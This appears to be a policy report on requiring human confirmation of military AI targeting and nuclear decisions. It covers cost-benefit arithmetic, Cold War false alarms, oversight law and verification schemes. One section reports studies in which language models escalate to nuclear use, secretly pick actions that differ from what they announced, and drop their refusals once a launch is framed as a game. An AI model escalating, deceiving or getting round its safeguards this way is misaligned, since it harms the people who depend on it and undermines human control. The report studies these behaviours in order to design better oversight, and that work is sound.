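The reviewer also has costs. If the reviewer wrongly stops a share f of the right proposals, and each of those missed attacks costs V, the average cost is (1 − p)·f·V per proposal. Waiting for an answer costs a further D each time, for instance because targets move. Confirmation therefore pays when

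p·c·L > (1 − p)·f·V + D

Suppose that missing one lawful target is a loss of 1 (V = 1) and acting on a wrong proposal is a loss of L. Suppose also that 1 proposal in 100 is wrong, the reviewer stops half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones, and the delay to each proposal is a loss of 0.05. Out of 1,000 proposals, 10 are wrong and the reviewer stops five of them, which avoids a loss of 5L. The reviewer also stops about 50 of the 990 right ones, a loss of about 50, and the delays add another 50. Confirmation is worthwhile if 5L is more than about 100, which means L must be more than about 20.

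The table keeps the same costs and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Share of those the reviewer stops | Loss above which confirmation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | About 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | About 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | About 20,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | About 200,000 |

If one wrong attack does a million times as much harm as a missed target, confirmation is worthwhile in every row. Even in the last row, it prevents an average of 0.5 units of harm per proposal and causes 0.1. The last two rows may overstate the reviewer's catch rate, since people tend to miss more of the errors that rarely occur, but confirmation in the last row would still be worthwhile if the reviewer caught just over 1 per cent of errors.

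In these units, L is roughly the number of lawful targets a force should be willing to miss to avoid one wrong attack. Choosing L is a moral judgement, and reasonable people will choose different numbers. If the wrong attack is an underwater drone blowing up a rock, L might be below one. If it is a strike on a farm truck with a family inside, many people would put L in the hundreds or higher. A strike that started a war between nuclear powers would be so much worse than a missed rocket launcher that the exact value of L hardly matters.

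A check can be worth its cost and still leave most of the danger in place. In the last row, where L is a million, review reduces the average loss from wrong attacks only from 10 to 9.5 per proposal. Raising the catch rate from 5 to 50 per cent would reduce it by another 4.5, which is 45 times the cost of the check. A force that accepts the case for a poor check at these stakes should therefore be willing to spend a lot on a better one, or to ask whether it needs the software at all.

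The calculation also assumes that requiring a reviewer does not change the software. Green worried that it does, because officials accept worse software when they know a person will check it. If the reviewer catches only 5 per cent of wrong proposals, slightly worse software is enough to cancel the benefit. For example, if officials accept software that is wrong 1.1 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, about 1.05 per cent of proposals will result in wrong attacks, compared with 1 per cent for the better software with no reviewer.

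### Mistakes that arrive together

This report has so far considered only the average number of errors. But a force that makes 10 mistakes most weeks is in a different position from one that makes none for years and then 1,000 in a day.

Suppose software handles 1,000 engagements and has a 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent, the average number of errors is 10 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far results usually fall from the average, is about 3 (√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)). The chance of 30 or more errors is less than one in a million. Now suppose the software has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault that makes it get every engagement wrong, and otherwise works perfectly. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 100 (1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99)), and the chance of 30 or more errors is 1 in 100.

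Machines are prone to the second pattern because every unit may run the same software. A bad update or an outdated database affects all of them at once, and a decoy that fools one drone can be used against the rest. Soldiers can share faults too, as the Patriot crews and the team watching Kabul did. But soldiers vary more than copies of a program do, so a thousand of them are unlikely to misread the same kind of picture in the same way at the same time.

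If each mistake did the same harm, the expected harm would be equal under both patterns, and a cautious government would have little reason to prefer one to the other. In war, harm probably grows faster than the number of mistakes. An enemy may accept that one strike on a barracks was an accident, but would not believe that fifty were. If harm grew with the square of the number of mistakes, ten mistakes would be a hundred times as bad as one. The expected harm would then be about 110 times that of a single mistake with independent errors, and 10,000 times with the shared fault.

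Confirmation can be especially useful against a shared fault, because catching one error can stop the rest. Suppose the fault makes all 1,000 proposals wrong, and a reviewer who sees them one after another has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing each error. If the commander switches the software off after the first catch, an average of 19 wrong attacks will go ahead instead of 1,000. At the pace of the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, 19 strikes would take about 27 minutes.

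This benefit depends on the reviewer having a new chance to catch the error each time. If the reviewer sees only a summary that the faulty software wrote, and the summary looks fine, the thousandth review will be as useless as the first. Someone also has to treat a rejected target as a possible symptom of a software fault, because an officer who only deletes the bad entry has prevented one mistake out of 1,000.

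### Machines reacting to machines

Several programs can together cause a disaster even when each works as its owners intended. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to the US market regulators' joint report, an investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

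High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then rapidly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. An automatic safeguard then paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of share trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a penny a share.

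The flash crash is good evidence that testing programs one at a time can miss what they will do together. It is weaker evidence for human confirmation, since nobody could have approved each trade and a machine provided the pause that helped. But it does suggest that a delay can be useful in itself. If two countries' drones fired back automatically, each reply would trigger the next. Requiring a person to approve each reply would slow the exchange to human speed, even if that person never caught a mistake. D in the inequality above would then become a benefit.

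A country would gain from such a delay only if it could withstand the other side's fire while it waited. Unlike the exchanges, it also could not cancel anything afterwards.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

The best-known cases of people overriding a catastrophic machine error come from the Cold War. None involved AI, but the arrangement resembled today's decision-support systems.

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had accidentally fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

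On 3 June 1980, displays at the US Strategic Air Command showed a constantly changing number of incoming missiles, while those at the North American air defence headquarters showed none. Bomber crews started their engines. The system regularly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent computer chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The fault caused another false alarm three days later.

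On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He did not trust the system, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and had no confirmation from ground radars. He later said he had not been sure the alarm was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

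Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have held back even if he had passed the warning on. The American alarms also went through several people. These cases therefore support having several checks more than relying on one person's nerve.

Independent information mattered here too. In 1979 the same false attack appeared on screens in different places, so having more people look at those screens would not have helped. The officers found the error because they could check the sensors. In 1980 the two headquarters' displays disagreed. Petrov had the least information, but his idea of what a real attack would look like did not come from the satellites.

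A similar check seems to have worked on AI-generated intelligence in 2026. In September, CNN reported that US forces on patrol had prepared to board a merchant ship because they believed it was carrying nuclear material. According to the Chinese state broadcaster's account of the CNN report (陈, 2026, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*), an officer looked at the intelligence again just before the operation and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The story is second-hand and gives few details. If it is accurate, the officer caught the mistake by asking where the report had come from. Rereading the report's conclusions might not have revealed it.

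The three Cold War cases show that people can catch such errors but not how reliably they do so. People who caught only 37 per cent of false alarms would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The evidence is also skewed towards successes, because a failure might have left nobody to record it.

### When holding fire could also be catastrophic

Petrov would have been badly wrong if the missiles had been real. In the earlier examples, wrongly rejecting a proposal meant only missing a target, so V was small. With a warning of nuclear attack, V could be enormous as well.

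Suppose that ignoring a real attack is exactly as bad as responding to a false one, so that V = L, and that both losses are so large that the delay hardly matters. The inequality then reduces to p·c > (1 − p)·f, so the result depends on the share of warnings that are false and how well the reviewer can distinguish them from real ones, not on the size of the loss. If the reviewer rejects half of the false warnings and 5 per cent of the real ones, confirmation reduces the expected loss when more than about 9 per cent of warnings are false. If the reviewer rejects 5 per cent of each, and so cannot tell them apart, more than half of the warnings have to be false.

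By either standard, the record supports confirmation, because every known warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false. But nearly all came in peacetime. If two nuclear powers were already fighting and one had threatened to use its missiles, a warning would be much more likely to be real.

For most nuclear powers, however, V is probably well below L. Launching missiles in reply punishes the attacker and may destroy some of its unfired weapons, but it does not stop the missiles already on their way. A country with submarines at sea can do much of this later, after it knows whether the attack was real. Waiting is more dangerous for a country with a few missiles at known sites, because a first strike might destroy them all. The case for slow, careful confirmation is therefore strongest for countries whose weapons can survive an attack.

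The same reasoning explains why ship defence is different. If a Phalanx fires at a false radar echo, the usual loss is some ammunition, but if it waits too long to fire at a real missile, sailors may die. A mistaken shot could do much more harm when an airliner might be nearby, as in the Vincennes case.

### Error rates that nobody can measure

Nobody knows the probability of a mistake in a situation that has never happened. An armed force can test whether software confuses trucks with rocket launchers, but it cannot observe a thousand nuclear crises and count the mistakes. Simulations help only if they resemble the real event, which the people who build them have never seen either.

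In the example with a loss of a million and a catch rate of 5 per cent, confirmation is worthwhile whenever more than about one proposal in 500,000 is wrong. Testers would need about 1.5 million realistic trials without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the software errs less often than this. Testing is therefore unlikely ever to show that software is reliable enough to go without a human check on decisions that could start a nuclear war.

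The case for confirmation should rest on an estimate of how likely a particular kind of mistake is to lead to catastrophe. Without one, someone could justify requiring a person's approval for every drone strike by imagining a worse catastrophe and multiplying it by a tiny probability. Suppose that one mistaken strike in 10,000 near a nuclear power's border would start a war with a loss of a million. This adds 100 to the expected loss from each mistaken strike. With the values in the first table and software that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, that added loss alone would justify a reviewer who catches half the errors, but not one who catches 5 per cent. In a remote desert, the chance of escalation might be one in a billion, which would add almost nothing to the expected loss.

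The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and any real estimate would be very uncertain. But missed strikes rarely carry a comparable risk of starting a nuclear war, so the uncertainty usually favours checking. The inequality therefore supports confirmation most strongly for nuclear weapons and for strikes that another nuclear power could mistake for the start of a larger attack. It also supports confirmation for orders that would set off many engagements at once, but not for every attack.

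### Language models in nuclear war games

Researchers have had language models play war games to see how AI might behave in such a crisis. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each run an invented country, then repeated the game with other models. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a game about a US–China crisis. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

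In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games and 329 turns as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or a garbled order, and the opponent could not detect this.

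| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of all-out nuclear attack, or worse | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only one of the all-out wars was deliberate, and Gemini started it on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars came from simulated accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation raised each choice to the top of the scale. A person who had to approve the final order might have noticed that it differed from what the model had chosen, but that check would not address the model's choice, which was already extreme in both games.

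The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. As in the flash crash, each side's move could provoke the other, and a player could not easily tell a mistake from a deliberate move.

These results do not show that a model advising a real government would recommend nuclear war. The models were playing a game that somebody had to win, and their instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Some scenarios emphasised that an opportunity might not come again, and no humans played for comparison. But GPT-5.2's behaviour is a serious warning about testing. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Payne could not fully separate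 the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, but a tester who had run only the open-ended games would have badly underestimated the risk.

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and Scale AI, used single questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the scenario was worded, which produced 9,514 questions, and asked eight models each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

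The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini was the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and also the most likely to recommend not escalating, in 58 per cent. Because the scenarios have no correct answers, these percentages are not error rates and cannot be used as p in the inequality.

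The finding that answers were inconsistent is more useful to someone reviewing a model's advice. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so a commander who asks once may get a different recommendation from the same model on the next try. Asking several times is an easy way to check for this. But a consistent answer could still be wrong, and a second model may not be an independent check. Seven of the eight models, from developers in two countries, chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The experiment could not establish whether this reflected sound strategic reasoning or a shared bias.

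The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two invented countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. Nine models read the same history of nine rounds, and each made a single decision in the tenth. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of them recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Because a model's refusal can depend on the wording, it is a poor substitute for requiring a person to approve the launch.

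### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

Governments accept the case for human control most readily where the possible loss is greatest. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

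In the United States, Congress made this its policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under section 1638, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm an order is genuine. It also should not undermine the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section's title calls it a "sense of Congress", which usually expresses a view without creating an enforceable duty.

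The policy protects the execution of a launch order better than the steps before it. According to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. The errors in 1979, 1980 and 1983 were in the warnings. A president could receive a false warning from an AI system, decide to launch and have officers carry out the order by hand, and every step would include the required human action. A broad reading of "nuclear safeguards" might cover misleading warnings, but the policy does not explicitly require a source of information independent of the software.

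The United States and China made a similar promise to each other. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Chinese broadcaster's 2026 article describes the commitment in nearly the same terms. The policy in the US act is slightly different, since it refers to carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons rather than to the decision itself, though Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats the two policies as the same.

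Neither country gave up much. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the agreement did not come from a fear that either side was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. He called human control a good place to start. The commitment was also easy to make, because the statement included no way to verify what either side's software does.

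After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their September 2026 summit in Washington, both governments issued statements that included a channel for AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. If software misfired, one side could use such a channel to tell the other that an attack was a mistake. This would work only if someone noticed the mistake quickly and the other side believed the explanation.

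The next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, produced a broader but less documented claim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but that is a general principle and does not mention approving attacks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) says the leaders took contrasting approaches, with Trump warning that regulation could hold back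 innovation.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways in the same interview, saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version might cover a single drone strike, but the second would probably leave out the tank-hunting drone, even though one strike in the wrong place could lead to major military action. In either version, a person could be "involved" by approving an operation days before the first shot. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

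## How a law could require real human involvement

A law that required only a person's involvement would permit an officer to approve strikes on forty buildings after spending twenty seconds on each. A useful law therefore has to regulate what makes approval a meaningful check, such as what the officer can see and what happens by default. Eight kinds of rule do this, each addressing a different failure, and an armed force could evade each in a different way.

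| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost | How a force could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of each engagement | Nobody has looked at the particular target | Staff time, and lost strikes when jamming cuts the link | Approve targets in batches, or call a whole convoy one target |
| Limits on area, duration, target type and number of engagements | Whoever launched the weapon could not foresee what it would hit | Shorter searches and more launches | Keep renewing the limits, or launch more weapons |
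| No fire by default | A missed message or a tired operator leads to a strike | Missed targets when links fail | Leave the weapon in automatic mode |
| Minimum review time | Approval is too quick for any checking | Staff and delay | Open the file and do something else |
| A second source independent of the machine | The reviewer sees only the software's version | Scarce drones and analysts | Use two reports that rely on one database |
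| Two-person approval | One person's lapse or misconduct | Twice the staff, and more lawful targets rejected | Let the second person copy the first |
| A right to refuse | The reviewer sees a problem but fears raising it | Some lost lawful strikes | Punish refusals informally |
| Logs and outside audit | Nobody can establish afterwards what happened | Cleared auditors and a risk of leaks | Record only the click |

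### Rules for the weapon

A confirmation rule depends on what counts as confirming. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of scientists who campaign for robot arms control, complained that the Pentagon's directive left this unclear. It didn't specify, for example, whether an operator had to place a cursor on the target or only say "go". They suggested that a treaty could require one unmistakable action to select a target when there is any ambiguity, and another to open fire. Such a rule might have prevented the unintended Patriot shot that killed Lieutenant White.

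The law also has to limit how old an approval can be when an attack takes place. Human Rights Watch told states in May 2025 that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", as Varella records. An expiry time on each approval would put this into practice. Approval to strike a parked lorry might lapse after a few minutes, and approval to strike a remote ammunition store after a day.

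A law could limit the weapon itself when nobody can confirm each target. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS lists limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, and would also stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters. Area is only a rough guide to risk, so a more direct limit would cap how many objects the weapon may examine. If software mistakes one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a rocket launcher, a drone that has to stop after examining 100 vehicles has about a 1 per cent chance of attacking an ordinary one. A thousand such drones would still make about ten mistakes, so the cap has to cover the whole operation.

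The Pentagon's rule that a weapon must break off or ask for further input when its allotted time runs out only partly makes holding fire the default. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes this as human control in the sense of a "finger on the button", which is too generous because the weapon can begin any number of attacks before its time runs out. A stronger rule would keep the weapon unarmed until a person approved a particular target.

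Missile defence would need an exemption. Gubrud and Altmann would allow automatic fire only under human supervision and only to protect places or vehicles with people in them. The system would have to hold fire until the last safe moment so that a person could decide first. With the subsonic missile and close-range interceptor described earlier, a crew would have up to 82 seconds, but using that time would mean giving up an earlier shot.

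### Rules for the reviewer

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day. At 20 seconds each, review takes about 5.6 hours, so one officer could do it in a shift. At ten minutes each, it takes about 167 hours, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. If two people review every target separately, that doubles to about 333 hours and 42 officers, before allowing for breaks and leave.

This takes many more people than a single officer, but far fewer than the software saves. With 42 reviewers added, the 20-person Maven cell in the US Army exercises would still be about 3 per cent the size of the staff it matched.

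It is harder to have enough reviewers for peak periods than for the average load. If 200 proposals arrive in one hour, seven reviewers who spend ten minutes on each proposal need almost five hours to clear them. A commander can probably wait that long to bomb a warehouse, but not to bomb a launcher that is about to fire.

A minimum review time works best with a second source for the reviewer to check. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and to hold fire otherwise. Read literally, this would rule out most attacks at night or through cloud, because radar and thermal pictures are processed data. A more practical rule would require one source that the same fault could not have corrupted. For the school in Minab, a recent photograph or a public map would have qualified,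 but a second program reading the same old database would not.

Two-person approval has the same weakness if both people see the same information. Suppose each reviewer misses half of the wrong targets, and a strike needs both approvals. A quarter of the wrong targets get through if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but the share could stay close to half if both read the same misleading summary. A second reviewer adds salary costs and also leads the force to reject more lawful targets. Two people who each wrongly reject 5 per cent of lawful targets will together reject nearly 10 per cent if their mistakes are independent. The law should therefore require that the first reviewer's decision be hidden from the second and that, where possible, the two use different sources.

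To protect a right to refuse, the law could require a written reason for approvals as well as refusals. It could also turn the right into a duty. Gubrud and Altmann would require operators to refuse any system that does not give them firm control over which target it attacks. A duty protects a junior officer who wants to refuse, because approving without enough information becomes riskier than refusing. But it could also make that officer the easiest person to blame, so commanders should face penalties for failing to give officers enough time and information to decide.

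Useful logs would record what the software recommended, what the reviewer saw and decided, how long the review took, and what investigators later found at the site. Auditors from outside the chain of command would compare the logs with reports of civilian harm. Armed forces need to plan for this before they buy the software. SIPRI (2026) identifies procurement as the stage at which officials carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. If a contract does not require the software to save what the reviewer's screen showed, investigators may be unable to recover it later.

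### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most developed civilian law on human oversight. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

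For most systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a minimum review time, an independent source or a person's approval of each output. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to pick people out on cameras. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the closest civilian equivalent to confirming a target, because the reviewers must decide whether the system has identified the right person.

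EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Mistakes by these authorities can lead to arrest or deportation, so the check may be missing where people most need it. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and an operator who has already accepted a match is unlikely to reassess it independently.

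None of this covers military targeting. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that people supply or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military matters. Because of the word "exclusively", a recognition program shared by an army and a police force would probably still be covered when the police use it. The boundary may be hard to apply because, as Verfassungsblog points out, national security and public security are difficult to tell apart.

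Article 14 does not apply yet, so there is no evidence of how well it works. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay was partly because technical standards were late. A government that copied Article 14 into military law could expect the same problem, because it is much harder to specify how to tell whether oversight is effective than to require it.

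### Testing what reviewers catch

Inspectors could check human oversight with a list of questions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples based on Article 14: whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. These questions check only whether safeguards are present, so the officer with the ranked list could pass all of them and still approve nearly every wrong target.

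A law could instead require tests of how well reviewers perform. Organisers would insert targets they know to be wrong into training and exercises, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they insert 100 and the reviewers catch 80, the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of about 8 points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100)). If the law required a rate of at least 70 per cent, the unit could be judged to pass with some confidence, since the likely range is 72 to 88 per cent. If the organisers had inserted only 20 and the reviewers had caught 16, the margin would be about 18 points, too wide to tell whether the unit met the standard. Because an officer who refused everything would catch every wrong target, the organisers would also have to count how many lawful targets the reviewers reject.

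Realistic tests take time because people miss more errors when errors are rare, so the test must keep them rare. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, a test with 100 errors requires reviewing 10,000 proposals. At ten minutes each, this would occupy the 21 officers for ten days. Making one proposal in ten wrong would cut that to a day, but the result would probably overstate how well the officers catch errors. A force could run the shorter test often and the realistic one before a new system enters service. It would also need to retest after major software updates, a problem that Langer and colleagues raise for civilian systems.

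Airports already use this method. An EU regulation, reproduced by the legal site Lexploria, describes threat image projection, in which equipment adds virtual images of weapons and other threats to X-rays of real bags to improve screeners' performance. The regulation suggests reviewing the requirements at least every two years, particularly the size of the image library, and EU rules still had a section on the technique in 2015, according to Gibraltar Laws. The method is riskier in military targeting, because an officer who approved a false target during a real operation could kill someone, whereas a screener who misses a virtual bomb endangers nobody. Inserted errors therefore belong in exercises unless engineers can guarantee that a false file never reaches a weapon.

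A force could still cheat by choosing obvious errors or warning officers when a test was coming. Outside auditors should therefore choose the errors, preferably from past cases that investigators have resolved, and run the test at a wartime pace. Failure should also have consequences, such as the unit losing its authority to approve the software's proposals until it passes.

Performance tests work only where there is a right answer, so they cannot assess the value judgement in proportionality. Langer and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with testing fairness, because no system can satisfy all of its several definitions at once. Auditors could still check whether reviewers had considered the expected harm and whether different reviewers reached very different conclusions.

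### Two-person rules and coded locks

Nuclear forces use physical barriers instead of relying on people to follow a confirmation rule. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Pentagon handbook, describes several of them. Missile crews on land and in submarines need a code from outside before they can launch. A permissive action link, a coded lock fitted to some weapons, prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Modern weapons also need a signal of human intent, which is a pattern of long and short electrical pulses. A person has to enter the pattern, and designers may not store it in the weapon. A wrong pattern locks a switch in a safe position. In some missile silos, two people must turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

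The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires at least two authorised people wherever someone could tamper with a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to spot a mistake promptly, and must act at once to stop it. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. Commanders must report a violation whenever someone alone had the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touched nothing.

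That last idea would work well for targeting. A law could make it a reportable violation to approve a target without an independent source, even if the target turned out to be lawful. Investigators would then learn about weak reviews without waiting for a strike to hit a school.

Coded locks would work on some weapons. A drone could fly unarmed until its operator sent a code for one target, and software alone could not supply the code. A pilot who locks a drone onto a truck could send the code before jamming cut the link. A drone searching for launchers deep inside a jammed area could not receive the code and so could not attack, but the rule that the lock enforces would already forbid that attack. Codes for thousands of cheap drones would also be harder to distribute and protect than codes for a small nuclear arsenal, and soldiers under fire would have strong reasons to bypass the locks.

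Nuclear controls mainly ensure that an order is genuine and that nobody carries it out alone. They do not require a second person to agree with the decision, because the US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Hardware can prove that a person acted, but the law would still have to require an independent source and a performance test to give any assurance that the person judged well.

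### Verifying that a person decided

States that accept such rules will want to know whether their rivals obey them. Checking this may be harder than counting missiles, because an inspector may not be able to see whether a weapon can fire without human approval. Gubrud and Altmann warned that turning a supervised weapon into an autonomous one could be as simple as flipping a switch in its software. An inspector could confirm that a drone needed approval for every shot and still not know whether its software was changed the next day.

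*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that arms control has mostly avoided this problem by monitoring hardware, because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is fairly hopeful that states can verify agreements on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, if they prepare well in advance. Such verification helps little with a weapon that runs on one small commercial computer, as the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia apparently did.

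Networks make inspection harder still. If any of several sensors or programs could supply a target, inspecting the launcher reveals little about who chose that target. Aurel Sari notes in EJIL: Talk! that under the Geneva text, parts that are not themselves weapons might need the legal review that the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. That would give lawyers a reason to examine the targeting software, but each state would conduct its own review, and its rivals would not see it.

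Gubrud and Altmann proposed verifying the person's decision instead of the weapon's design. Their scheme would work as follows.

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a sealed device computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the record. The device stores it with the time of the order.
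3. The state keeps the record itself. An international organisation collects only the hashes and times during inspections, and they reveal nothing about the operation.
4. A similar device on the weapon records when it fires. It also receives the console's code over the radio link straight after the attack, which shows that the weapon and the console were in contact.
5. If there is good evidence that a weapon acted alone, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the hash.

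They call the device a "glass box" because anyone could examine its hardware and software. If a drone fired at a truck at 14:03:20, a matching order sealed at 14:03:05 would be evidence that a person had approved the shot. An order sealed at 14:03:40, or no order at all, would suggest that the drone had acted alone.

*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) reports that critics had already called a ban unverifiable by the time of the 2014 Geneva meeting. They said that states would never let foreigners inspect their software, that even well-written code is hard to interpret, and that developers could hide or encrypt the important parts. A weapon with a cockpit or a radio link might still be able to act alone. Gubrud replied that inspectors need not prove that a weapon lacks autonomy if they can confirm that a human controlled each attack. This answers the objections about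 reading code, but the scheme has other problems.

A one-way attack drone destroys its glass box when it explodes. The drone also cannot receive the console's code after the attack, and jamming may have cut the link earlier. The console's record would survive, but without the weapon's record it would be hard to show which drone the order went to. The scheme therefore suits reusable, missile-firing drones much better than the cheap exploding drones now used in large numbers at the front in Ukraine.

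A hash also proves only that nobody has changed the record since the device sealed it. A state could feed the console staged video, or build some drones without glass boxes and not register them. Gubrud and Altmann thought that large programmes would be hard to hide because autonomous weapons would need extensive testing. That was more reassuring in 2013 than it is now, when a small company can test ten quadcopters at the front. A state accused of a violation could also say it had lost the record, so the treaty would have to treat a missing record as evidence against that state.

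The officer with the ranked list would pass this kind of check, because every approval would have a valid seal. But the sealed record would include what the officer saw and when, so investigators could see how little the officer had to review. A country could use the same method at home without a treaty. If its parliament's auditors held the hashes, a unit could not rewrite its logs undetected after a bad strike. Domestic use avoids most of the diplomatic objections and could start with software that a force already owns.

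### Rules that tighten with the stakes

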